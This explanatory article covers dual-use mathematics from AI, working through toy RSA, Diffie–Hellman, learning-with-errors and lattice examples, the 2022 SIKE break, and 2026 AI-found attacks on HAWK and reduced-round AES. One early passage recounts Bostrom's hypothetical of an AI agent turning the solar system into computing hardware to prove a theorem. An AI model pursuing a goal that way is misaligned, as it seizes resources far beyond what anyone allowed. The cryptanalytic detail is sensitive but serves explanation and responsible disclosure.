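# Dual-Use Mathematics from AI: Codebreaking, Faster Algorithms and Weapons Design

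## Why correct mathematics can be dangerous

Dual-use mathematics is correct mathematics that serves harmful purposes as well as harmless ones. One theorem about whole numbers may secure a bank transfer, and another may let a stranger read or forge it. The best-known denial that pure mathematics has harmful uses comes from the English number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "real mathematics has no effects on war". Hardy used "real" for work such as advanced number theory, as opposed to applied or elementary mathematics. He wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years. Skovsmose, in *Hardy's deep sigh*, calls Hardy's denial the thesis of innocence. The magazine *Plus* connects it with his pacifism, on the reasoning that mathematics with no applications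 can do no harm.

In his preface, reprinted with notes in *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019), Hardy concedes that early readers had made important criticisms of the section on war. He left the section unchanged and put their points in a note at the end.

Pure mathematics was already in secret military use when the *Apology* appeared. Polish codebreakers had broken the German Enigma cipher in the 1930s, starting from Marian Rejewski's use of the theory of permutations, a piece of pure algebra, and their British colleagues were reading Enigma traffic the year the book came out. Number theory was not used this way for another generation. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, which AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes as the first practical public-key encryption available to the public. (Clifford Cocks,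 at the British signals agency GCHQ, had found an equivalent scheme in 1973, which the agency kept secret until 1997.) In public-key cryptography each user publishes one key and keeps the matching key secret. RSA works because anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. According to SciLogs' *The Internet Chronicles*, Rivest and Shamir, both computer scientists, spent about a year proposing schemes, and Adleman, the mathematician, kept breaking them.

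AI systems now produce large amounts of pure mathematics. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026. Some people expect this ability to be safe in a mathematics-only AI, a system that has no model of people or of itself and whose questions, training and outputs stay within formal mathematics. Such a system cannot plan to deceive people or to protect itself, because it has no model of either. Its outputs are formal statements, so people can check them with a proof checker instead of trusting the system.

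### Aims and outputs

That expectation, which has its critics, answers the worry about an AI system's goals but leaves another worry untouched. Williams recounts the standard illustration of the first worry, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the agent converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. All the harm in this story comes from how the agent pursues the proof, and the theorem itself is harmless.

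A program with no aims beyond the next proof could produce a correct and fast method for factoring large numbers. Even if the program deceived nobody and seized nothing, anyone who had the method could read messages that RSA protects and forge signatures that rely on it. The method is usable because it is correct, although correctness counts as a safety property in most discussions of AI. A proof checker's certificate would even save the holder from having to test it. Dual-use mathematics is about this kind of harm, which does not depend on the aims, if any, of whatever found the theorem.

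For the same reason, a model's mathematics can be dangerous even if its abilities are narrow. Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the recent proofs may not generalise far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the model would be less dangerous acting in the world itself, but a factoring method it found would be just as dangerous, because the person using it would supply the worldly knowledge the model lacks.

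### Information hazards and decisive results

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) introduced the general term "information hazard" for this kind of danger. He defined it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to mathematics. A data hazard is a set of specific details that could be used to do harm, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or a complete, fast factoring algorithm. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without the details. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can lead others to try to replicate it, so a laboratory that announced it could factor quickly would reveal something useful even if it kept the method secret. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a powerful use of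 facts that are already public.

Bostrom's military examples mostly take the view of someone who holds a secret and fears a leak, such as an army that invents a weapon and then faces it in the next war because the enemy has copied it. Codebreaking fits these examples less well, because outsiders may have more to fear from the secret being kept than from a leak. As long as only one party knows how to break a cipher, everyone else goes on trusting it. Publishing the method makes it available to more attackers, but it also lets users know they should stop relying on the cipher.

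Few hazardous results would shift the balance of power between states or companies. A result is strategically decisive if it gives its holder an advantage that rivals cannot offset in the time they have. Whether a theorem qualifies depends on how large the advantage is, how few others share it and how long it lasts.

The size of the danger depends on how much the result adds to what its holder could already do, and on how much relies on the thing attacked. A method that completely breaks an obscure cipher may be less dangerous than one that makes a cipher used everywhere somewhat easier to attack.

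Exclusivity depends on who else knows the result, including rivals who found it independently and kept it secret. It is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, and it is central to the December 2026 warnings about unpublished weaknesses.

How long a lead lasts depends on how soon rivals rediscover the result, steal it, or stop relying on whatever it defeats. Bostrom is pessimistic about long leads in military technology. He suggests that leaks may speed up as the gap widens, and that a country may be unable to hide weapons much more than a generation ahead of its enemy's. If so, racing ahead only makes both sides advance faster. This may not apply well to theorems. A theorem fits in a file, so it is easier to steal than a weapon, but it may also be easier to hide. Weapons have to be built and tested, often in view of satellites, while someone can use a theorem to decrypt recorded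 messages without leaving a trace.

### Which results carry the hazard

Solutions to most famous open problems would fail this test simply because their practical effects would be too small. AI Frontiers describes the AI results of summer 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, as tremendous accomplishments that have left daily life almost unchanged. A rough way to sort results is to ask whether they let somebody compute something that nobody could before.

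Results that confirm what everyone already assumed do not, and the Riemann hypothesis is the plainest case. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p, so facts about the function are also facts about primes. Mathematicians extend the function to the complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even integers, have real part 1/2.

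On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's general-purpose model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By that evening Sutherland had replayed all 175,187 modules through a checker with no rejections (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

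Proving the Riemann hypothesis does "nothing at all" to encryption, according to Sophie Schmieg in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026). Cryptographers do use a related result, the prime number theorem of 1896, to estimate how long it takes to generate an RSA key. The theorem states that the number of primes below x is roughly x/ln x. Among numbers of 1,024 bits, the size of the primes in a common RSA key, about one in 710 is prime, so a program that picks odd numbers at random should expect some 355 tries. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the true count of primes differs from a refined version of the estimate, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x, by at most a constant times √x · ln x. At 1,024 bits, that discrepancy is less than one part in 10^140, which is too small to affect key generation.

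Knowing more about how primes are distributed helps attackers no more than it helps key generators. *New Findings About Prime Number Distribution Almost Certainly Irrelevant to Cryptography* (Schneier, 2018) said of an earlier discovery that RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, which is a separate problem from how primes are distributed. Finding primes faster would not make it possible to build a giant database of them indexed by their products, an idea a reader raised in a comment on that post. There are about 10^305 primes of exactly 1,024 bits, too many to store however well anyone understands their spacing. *The Overselling of Mathematics* (Amit, 2021) had dismissed the popular fear five years before the proof arrived, explaining that large primes were already easy to find, as RSA requires, and that finding them quickly does not help anyone to factor.

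There is also a more general reason, which does not depend on the details of RSA. Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so an attacker who thought its truth would make some procedure work could have run the procedure without waiting for a proof and checked the answer by multiplying two numbers. Programmers on the defending side did not wait for a proof either. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for primes whose guarantee rested on a generalised form of the hypothesis. Michael Rabin turned it into a randomised test with a tiny chance of error, and software used that version for decades.

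However, a proof contains more than its conclusion. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March 2026 interview, quoted by Williams, that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians have barely begun to understand the 17 million lines. If those lines contain a new tool, someone may one day use it to attack a cipher, and the danger would then come from the tool, not from the conclusion. Cook (2026) likewise argues in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that a cryptographic attack needs a new idea, which confirming an old one does not provide.

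Discovering hidden structure is more dangerous. A cipher may seem hard to break only because nobody has noticed a pattern in it. SIKE, an encryption scheme built on maps between elliptic curves, had passed early rounds of evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when researchers broke it in 2022. AI Frontiers reports that the attack took an hour on a standard PC. It used a theorem that the number theorist Ernst Kani had published in a pure mathematics journal in 1997, 25 years before anyone noticed this use for it. The case is a clear example of an attention hazard and strong evidence against Hardy's thesis.

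Ciphers with more mathematical structure are more exposed to such discoveries. Cook repeats a remark by Ian Cassels that cryptography mixes mathematics with muddle, and that without the muddle an opponent can turn the mathematics against its user. AES, the standard cipher for two parties who already share a secret key, is mostly muddle. RSA and its relatives are much more mathematical, as are the lattice schemes meant to replace them, which rest on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cook sees no reason why the lattice schemes should be immune to new discoveries.

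New algorithms satisfy the sorting rule most directly, since an algorithm is a way of computing something. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient method for factoring on a quantum computer. No machine could run it, so it was of no immediate use to codebreakers, but cryptographers began almost at once to look for schemes that would resist it. Bryan Roberts (2026) points out in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?* that no known theoretical barrier rules out fast factoring on ordinary computers. Roberts compares factoring with testing whether a number is prime, for which Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena surprised mathematicians with a fast method in 2002. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because Miller and Rabin's test was already fast and the 2002 method added certainty more than speed. Still, no barrier is known, and decades of failed attempts at fast factoring are evidence about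 the limits of the people who tried as well as the difficulty of the problem.

Lower bounds and security proofs mostly help defenders. A lower bound is a proof that every possible method for solving a problem needs at least a certain number of steps. A security proof shows that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Public-key cryptography currently rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no efficient method exists for solving the underlying problems. A strong enough lower bound would prove such an assumption, and attackers would learn from it only which approaches can't work. But a lower bound has to rule out every procedure, while an attack needs only one that works, so a system equally good at finding attacks and proving lower bounds would probably find attacks first, where they exist.

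### Three routes from theorem to power

Codebreaking is the shortest route from correct mathematics to harm, and the one with the most evidence. An attacker needs only the method, a computer, and some intercepted messages or a public key.

Faster algorithms for optimisation and simulation are another source of danger. A company or state that could schedule, design or predict with much less computation than its rivals would gain an advantage in many activities at once, provided that the speed-up appears at the problem sizes people work with and not only at extremely large ones.

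Weapons design is the remaining route, and the one where mathematics alone achieves the least. Relativity, Hardy's second example, accounts for the energy that a fission bomb releases, but building the bomb also took nuclear physics, experiments, uranium and factories. A better theorem shortens only some of that work.

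## How hard problems protect data, and what it means to break one

Every public-key scheme depends on a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, hard to undo. RSA is the easiest scheme to work through by hand. A toy version with two small primes has the same parts as real RSA but is easy to break.

### RSA with small numbers

Alice wants strangers to be able to send her secret messages. She picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get N = 33. She then works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. She chooses 3 as her public exponent, which has no factor in common with 20. Her secret exponent, multiplied by 3, must equal one more than a multiple of 20, so she can use 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. She publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 20 and 7 secret.

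Bob wants to send Alice the number 4. He cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, which is 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33 to get the remainder 4. Together, the two steps raise Bob's number to the 21st power. The method works for every message because, by a theorem of Euler's, raising a whole number to the 21st power does not change its remainder on division by 33. Alice can also sign a message by using the keys in the opposite order. She raises the message to her secret power, and anyone can cube the result to check that it came from her.

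An eavesdropper, Eve, sees 33, 3 and 31. Once she notices that 33 is 3 × 11, she can compute 20 and then 7, exactly as Alice did. She can then read everything people send to Alice, including old messages she has recorded, and sign in Alice's name. Real keys commonly use an N of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, which makes only the factoring much harder for Eve. (Real systems also mix random padding into each message, because without it Eve could encrypt every likely message herself and see which one matched.) Nobody has proved that Eve has to factor N, and there may be an easier way to undo the cubing.

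### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

The key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976 relies on raising a number to a power, an operation that is hard to undo in this setting. Alice and Bob agree in public on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, computes 5^6 and publishes its remainder on division by 23, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15 and publishes 19, computed the same way. Alice then raises Bob's 19 to the power 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2. They now share a number that neither of them sent. To find it, Eve would have to work out which power of 5 leaves remainder 8. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which is trivial for 23 and very hard for a well-chosen prime of 2,048 bits.

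The elliptic-curve version replaces multiplication with a rule for adding points. The points are the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where every number is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed prime. Adding d copies of a point P gives another point, dP, and the problem is to recover d from P and dP. On a well-chosen curve, the best published method for ordinary computers takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points. For a 256-bit curve, that is about 2^128 operations, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security. In the talk *Breaking SIKE*, Castryck (2023), a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, said that nearly all the public-key cryptography then in use relied on factoring or on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms.

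### Noisy equations

The main replacements rely on lattice problems, and the most important of these is learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Suppose Alice's secret is a pair of numbers, s and t, and only remainders on division by 17 count. She publishes three equations, each with a right-hand side that may be wrong by 1:

4s + 7t ≈ 14

9s + 2t ≈ 2

6s + t ≈ 7

If the equations were exact, Eve could find the secret from the first two with school algebra. Solving them that way gives s = 5 and t = 4, but the left-hand side of the third equation is then 34, which leaves remainder 0, far from the published 7. The true secret, s = 3 and t = 5, gives 13, 3 and 6, each off by one from the published number.

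To send Alice a single bit, Bob adds some of her equations together. The first and third give 10s + 8t ≈ 4. To send a 0, he sends this equation unchanged. To send a 1, he adds 8, about half of 17, to the right side and sends 10s + 8t ≈ 12. Alice knows that 10s + 8t is exactly 70, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 17. If she receives 12, she subtracts 2 and gets 10. The small errors in the equations keep this from being exactly 8, but it is still much closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so Bob must have sent a 1.

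Eve can still break this example by trying the nine possible combinations of errors in the first two equations, because only one gives an answer that fits the third. But the number of combinations triples with each extra unknown, and the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512. Ordinary elimination also fails, because each step adds errors together until they are too large for Eve to recover the unknowns.

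The triples that exact equations could produce, such as (13, 3, 6), form a regular grid in three dimensions, called a lattice. The published triple (14, 2, 7) lies slightly off the grid, and Eve has to find the grid point it came from. The attacks known when NIST chose ML-KEM take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even on a quantum computer. ML-KEM uses module lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry shortens the keys. New results about module lattices appeared in November 2026.

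### Why nobody has proved these schemes secure

All these schemes rely on hardness assumptions, and proving one of them would settle the famous question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, whether or not it can find them that quickly. Factoring is in NP because Eve can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

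Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*, gives the argument in a few lines. Making a public key from a secret one is a quick calculation. Eve has the output and wants an input that produces it, and she can check any guess by running the calculation forwards. If P equals NP, every search with quickly checkable answers is itself quick, so Eve succeeds. Anyone who proved a public-key scheme secure would therefore have proved that P is not equal to NP. The same goes for any cipher whose key is much shorter than the messages it protects. (The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such searches must be, does not by itself make P equal to NP.)

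Proving that P differs from NP would not prove that cryptography is safe. It would show that some problems in NP have hard instances, but cryptographers need a way to generate random keys that are nearly all hard to break. Factoring could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds we might live in, through the story of a schoolmaster who wants to humiliate the young Gauss. The schoolmaster needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but that he can answer himself. A cryptographer needs the same thing, and the usual source of such problems is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse on nearly all inputs.

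| World | What is true there | Ciphers with a short shared key | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or near enough | No | No |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding one is itself hard | No | No |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to generate, but not together with their answers | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public | Yes | No |
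| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Yes | Yes |

In Minicrypt, the internet would lose public-key encryption but keep symmetric ciphers, so people who had already shared a short key could still talk in private. Digital signatures would survive, though ones built from one-way functions would have to replace RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. In AI Frontiers' description of daily life there, two people who wanted to use an encrypted messaging app might have to meet first and scan a code from each other's phones. For websites, a trusted company would hand out keys, perhaps on something like a SIM card, and could read all the traffic it helped to protect.

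Nobody knows which world we live in. AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus that it is one of the last two, because so many unrelated functions appear to be one-way that it would be surprising if none of them were. Public-key cryptography depends on far fewer problems. In 1995 Impagliazzo believed that fast methods for factoring and discrete logarithms would leave no candidate public-key scheme, and he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". That was too pessimistic even then, because the McEliece scheme, which relies on error-correcting codes, had existed since 1978. Lattices have since supplied more candidates. Breaking one scheme, or even several, would not show that we live in Minicrypt, because that would require a way to defeat every possible method of agreeing on a secret in public.

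### Structure, muddle and the one-time pad

Public-key schemes need algebraic structure to work. In the Diffie–Hellman exchange, Alice and Bob reach the same number because raising 5 to the power 6 and then to the power 15 gives the same result as using the powers in the opposite order. Without such a relation, two strangers could not arrive at a common secret. But Eve knows the relation too, and any further fact about it may help her find the secret.

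The designers of a symmetric cipher have no such constraint, because both parties already hold the key. AES-128 encrypts 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them together (except in the last round) and combines the result with part of the key. These steps have some algebraic structure, but the designers chose them to scramble the data thoroughly, and a more cautious designer could add rounds or lengthen the key. Cook puts AES in the same class as SHA-256, a function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, and says few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten either.

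That confidence comes from decades of failed attacks, since AES has no proof of security either. Cryptanalysts estimate its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on seven of the ten rounds. Like the earlier attacks it builds on, it requires the attacker to first obtain the encryptions of 2^105 texts of their own choosing, far more than all the world's computers could store.

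One cipher, the one-time pad, is secure whether or not P equals NP. Alice and Bob share a key, which is a random string of bits as long as the message. Alice encrypts the message by flipping each bit where the key has a 1. Suppose Eve intercepts 0110. If the key was 1010, the message was 1100, and if the key was 0011, it was 0101. Each of the 16 possible messages corresponds to exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so Eve can learn only the message's length from the intercepted text, whatever theorems or computers she has. The drawback is that Alice and Bob need one fresh key bit for every bit they will ever send, and they have to exchange the key safely beforehand. The pad also doesn't stop Eve from altering a message on its way.

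### Grades of break

Impagliazzo's worlds leave out practical questions about running time, such as whether an algorithm that takes n^100 steps would be of any use. But for anyone with data to protect, the seriousness of an attack depends on how many steps it takes.

An asymptotic break is an attack in which the number of steps grows more slowly with key length than people had believed possible. It may not make the keys in real use any easier to break. Suppose the best known attack on a scheme takes 2^(n/8) steps for a key of n bits, and a new one takes n^40. The new attack is far faster for very long keys, but at 1,024 bits it takes 2^400 steps, while the old one takes 2^128.

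An attack is more serious when it undercuts a scheme's claimed bits of security at the sizes people use. If the designers claimed 128 bits and the attack takes 2^110 operations, cryptographers will call the scheme broken, even though a machine performing 2^60 (about a billion billion) operations a second would need about 36 million years to carry out the attack. Cryptographers take such results seriously because later attacks often build on them.

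A break is practical if it works on deployed key sizes with resources that someone has. Whether an attack is practical can depend on the key size. Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, that cut the estimated work for a small key size from 2^64 to 2^38, which an ordinary computer can do. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not endanger any real system.

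These distinctions help in reading official statements. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording would fit an attack that only reduces security below the claimed level, or a practical attack that few people could afford to run.

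### The cost of factoring

The best published way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N. For N = 33, the squares of 10 and 1 will do, since 100 and 1 both leave remainder 1. The difference between the two numbers, 9, then shares the factor 3 with 33. For a large N, the sieve finds such a pair by collecting a huge number of smaller relations and combining them. Its running time is roughly

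exp((1.923 + o(1)) (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) stands for a term that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Ignoring that term gives rough cost ratios between key sizes. The first two sizes below are the factoring record that stood from 2020 until September 2026 and the one set that month.

| Size of N | Exponent in the formula | Cost compared with the row above |
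|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 54.8 | – |
| 896 bits | 56.7 | about 7 times |
| 1,024 bits | 60.1 | about 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | 81.0 | about a billion times |

The ratios are less reliable for the jump to 2,048 bits than for neighbouring sizes, because the ignored term may matter more there. Even so, someone who could factor 1,024-bit numbers with the sieve would still be far from able to break the 2,048-bit keys in common use. More hardware would not make up for a billionfold increase in work, but a better algorithm might. Something similar happened with discrete logarithms in 2013, when Antoine Joux and others found much faster methods for finite fields of small characteristic, a family of number systems that cryptographers then stopped trusting.

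Shor's algorithm would make factoring easy on a quantum computer by finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, the powers of 5 leave remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1 on division by 33, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 10. The fifth remainder, halfway through the period, is 23. Its neighbours 22 and 24 share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, which gives the factorisation. (Some starting numbers fail, and then one tries another.) For a large N, an ordinary computer has no known quick way to find the period. A quantum computer can work on many powers in superposition and use interference between them to find it. According to Castryck, the number of steps grows only as the cube of the length of N, and the method also solves elliptic-curve discrete logarithms. Deployed keys are safe from it only because nobody has built a large and reliable enough quantum computer.

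### How a theorem from 1997 broke SIKE

The 2022 attack on SIKE was both an asymptotic and a practical break, and it ran on ordinary hardware. SIKE grew out of SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* explains SIDH as a pair of walks through an enormous network. Each point is an elliptic curve, and each link is an isogeny, a map from one curve to another that respects the addition of points. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each takes a secret random walk, Alice along one type of link and Bob along another, and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Each then repeats their secret walk from the other's endpoint. Both arrive at the same curve, which gives them their shared key.

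Repeating a walk from an unfamiliar curve takes extra information, so Bob also publishes where his walk sends two particular points of the starting curve, and Alice does the same. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, slides made within days of the attack, notes that these points had always been a concern. Research from 2017 onwards had shown that they could reveal the secret if the two walks had very unequal lengths. SIKE's walks were nearly equal in length, and the best general attack still took about the fourth root of p steps, where p is the large prime in the scheme's parameters. For SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed to NIST, that is about 2^108 steps.

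On 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, both at KU Leuven, made their attack public. Quanta Magazine reports that Decru had been trying to generalise SIDH for another purpose, and when that failed he saw that his approach might work as an attack. Reading through the literature together, the two came across a theorem in Kani (1997), *The number of curves of genus two with elliptic differentials*, and had an attack within a day or two.

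Kani's theorem is about surfaces formed by pairing two elliptic curves. Isogenies also connect surfaces to one another, and a long chain of them that starts at a paired surface almost never ends at another. By Sutherland's count, the network has about p²/288 paired surfaces and about p³/2880 others, so a chain would end at a paired surface with probability about 10/p if its endpoint were random. The theorem gives the exact condition under which the chain does end at a paired surface, and that condition holds when the attacker has guessed Bob's path correctly.

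The attacker can therefore work out Bob's walk one piece at a time. She guesses the first few steps, which have only a handful of possibilities. From the guess and Bob's published points she builds a surface, follows the chain and checks whether the last surface splits. If it does, the guess was almost certainly right, and she moves on to the next steps. In SIKEp434, Bob's secret is a number of up to 137 digits in base 3. Guessing all of it at once could take some 10^65 attempts, but Sutherland estimates that this method needs about nine chains for every four digits, or about 300 in total.

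The first version of the program recovered a key for SIKEp434, the weakest version of the scheme, in 62 minutes on a single processor core. The stronger versions took about 2, 8 and 20 hours. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reports reduced times of 10 minutes for the weakest version and three and a quarter hours for the strongest. By October 2023, Castryck reported that other people's programs recovered keys in seconds on a laptop. Longer keys would not have made the scheme secure, because the attack's running time grows only as a power of the key length.

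Pope (2023), in *Eurocrypt 2023*, recounts that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale published their own attack a week later. It was slower but did not depend on SIKE's special starting curve. Damien Robert then combined the advantages of both attacks and proved that the method runs in polynomial time from any starting curve. The near-simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence of how quickly rivals catch up than it looks, because the groups already knew each other. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, the later paper by Maino, Martindale and others, mentions that Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas.

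Kani's theorem had been in print for 14 years when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop isogeny-based cryptography, had also worked on the kind of surfaces that Kani studied, but she missed the connection. She told Quanta Magazine, "shame on me for not thinking about it". If experts in both subjects can miss such a link for a decade, years without a published attack are weaker evidence of a scheme's safety than they seem. Castryck drew a similar lesson and asked whether cryptographers were underestimating the risk of an algorithmic breakthrough even for factoring and discrete logarithms. He also cited Rainbow, a signature scheme that was broken 17 years after its designers proposed it.

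The attack did not solve the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves, which Castryck said remained hard. It did not affect schemes that never publish the extra points, such as CSIDH and SQIsign. Cryptographers soon used the new technique to design several schemes, including SQIsignHD, a variant of SQIsign. These schemes use Robert's result that the images of a few points can serve as a compact description of an isogeny.

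## Attacks on ciphers that AI found in 2026

Castryck and Decru broke SIKE after searching the literature until they found an old theorem that applied. In 2026 a language model did comparable work on two other ciphers. Anthropic published the attacks on 28 July and credited them to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. One attack weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other speeds up a known attack on a shortened version of AES.

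Researchers had already used machine learning in codebreaking, by training neural networks on an algorithm's output. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a network on samples from Speck, a small cipher, until it could tell them from random data. From 2022 Emily Wenger and others trained networks on noisy equations like those in learning with errors, to recover the secret behind them. These attacks worked only on weakened ciphers or on small and unusually simple secrets. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) distinguishes them from the newer work, in which a language model studies the algorithm itself.

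### HAWK and a hidden symmetry

HAWK, a signature scheme from 2022, reached the third round of NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures in May 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was the only lattice scheme among the nine remaining candidates. Its attractions were its speed, its 555-byte signatures and its use of only whole-number arithmetic. Its security depends on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to recover a tidy description of a grid from a scrambled public one.

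For example, the arrows u = (5, 3) and v = (3, 2) generate the ordinary square grid in the plane, meaning that every grid point is a whole number of u's plus a whole number of v's. Suppose Alice publishes only their squared lengths, 34 and 13, and their inner product, 21, which fixes the angle between them. Eve knows that the grid is square, but she cannot see how the arrows lie in it. She has to find two combinations of u and v that are perpendicular and have length 1. The answer is 2u − 3v and −3u + 5v, which are the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Eve can check this from the published numbers, since the squared length of 2u − 3v is 4 × 34 − 12 × 21 + 9 × 13 = 1. She would find the answer quickly in two dimensions, but the grid in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for use, has 1,024. Anyone who finds perpendicular arrows of length 1 that generate that grid can sign in Alice's name.

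An automorphism is a symmetry of the grid, meaning a transformation that sends grid points to grid points and preserves all distances. Some symmetries, such as replacing every point by its opposite, are trivial because anyone can write them down from the public key. A nontrivial symmetry is much harder to spot in the scrambled description. In the example, reflection in the horizontal axis sends (x, y) to (x, −y), but in terms of Alice's arrows it sends u to 19u − 30v and v to 12u − 19v. If Eve learned those four numbers, she could use school algebra to work out that the points the reflection leaves in place are the multiples of 2u − 3v. She could then find half the secret by searching along a line instead of across a plane.

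In HAWK, the points that a suitable symmetry leaves fixed form a grid with half as many dimensions. The best methods for finding short vectors take roughly 2^(0.292d) steps in d dimensions, so halving d reduces the number of steps to its square root. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a nontrivial automorphism would therefore halve the scheme's bits of security. They did not have such an automorphism, and said their work did not affect HAWK at the time.

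Mythos Preview found a way to compute such a symmetry. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the full method. A HAWK secret key B is a two-by-two table of polynomials in a symbol ζ, where ζ^n = −1. Replacing ζ by −ζ flips the sign of every odd power and leaves the rules of arithmetic intact, but it turns B into a different table, B′. Eve looks for the table V that satisfies BV = B′. She can't calculate V directly without the key, but she can use the public key to compute the coefficients of two sets of linear equations that V must satisfy. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. V then gives Eve the symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles turns the symmetry into a working key.

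As far as Straznickas and Weis know, all earlier attacks of this kind used a different substitution, replacing ζ with 1/ζ. That substitution leads to a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions and loses much of the saving. The new lattice is also almost a square grid itself. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had published an algorithm for such grids that never has to solve a short-vector problem in more than about half the dimensions. The hardest search for HAWK-512 is therefore in 257 dimensions.

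Anthropic reported that the attack cut the work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. (The technical paper starts from 2^62.) These figures are rough. A laptop can do 2^38 elementary steps in a couple of minutes, but the real attack took a few hours on a 96-core server. It worked every time, on two keys generated by HAWK's official software. HAWK's designers set HAWK-256 as a target for attackers and never meant anyone to rely on it. For the sizes they did propose, the estimates fall from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Those totals use a cautious bound on how many short-vector problems the attack has to solve. With less cautious assumptions, Straznickas and Weis get about 2^81 and 2^147, nearly halving the original exponents.

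Nobody can easily carry out 2^81 operations of this kind, let alone 2^108, and larger keys would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main advantage was efficiency, and doubling the key size would have removed it. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, the day after publication. The attack does not work against Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, or against lattice cryptography in general.

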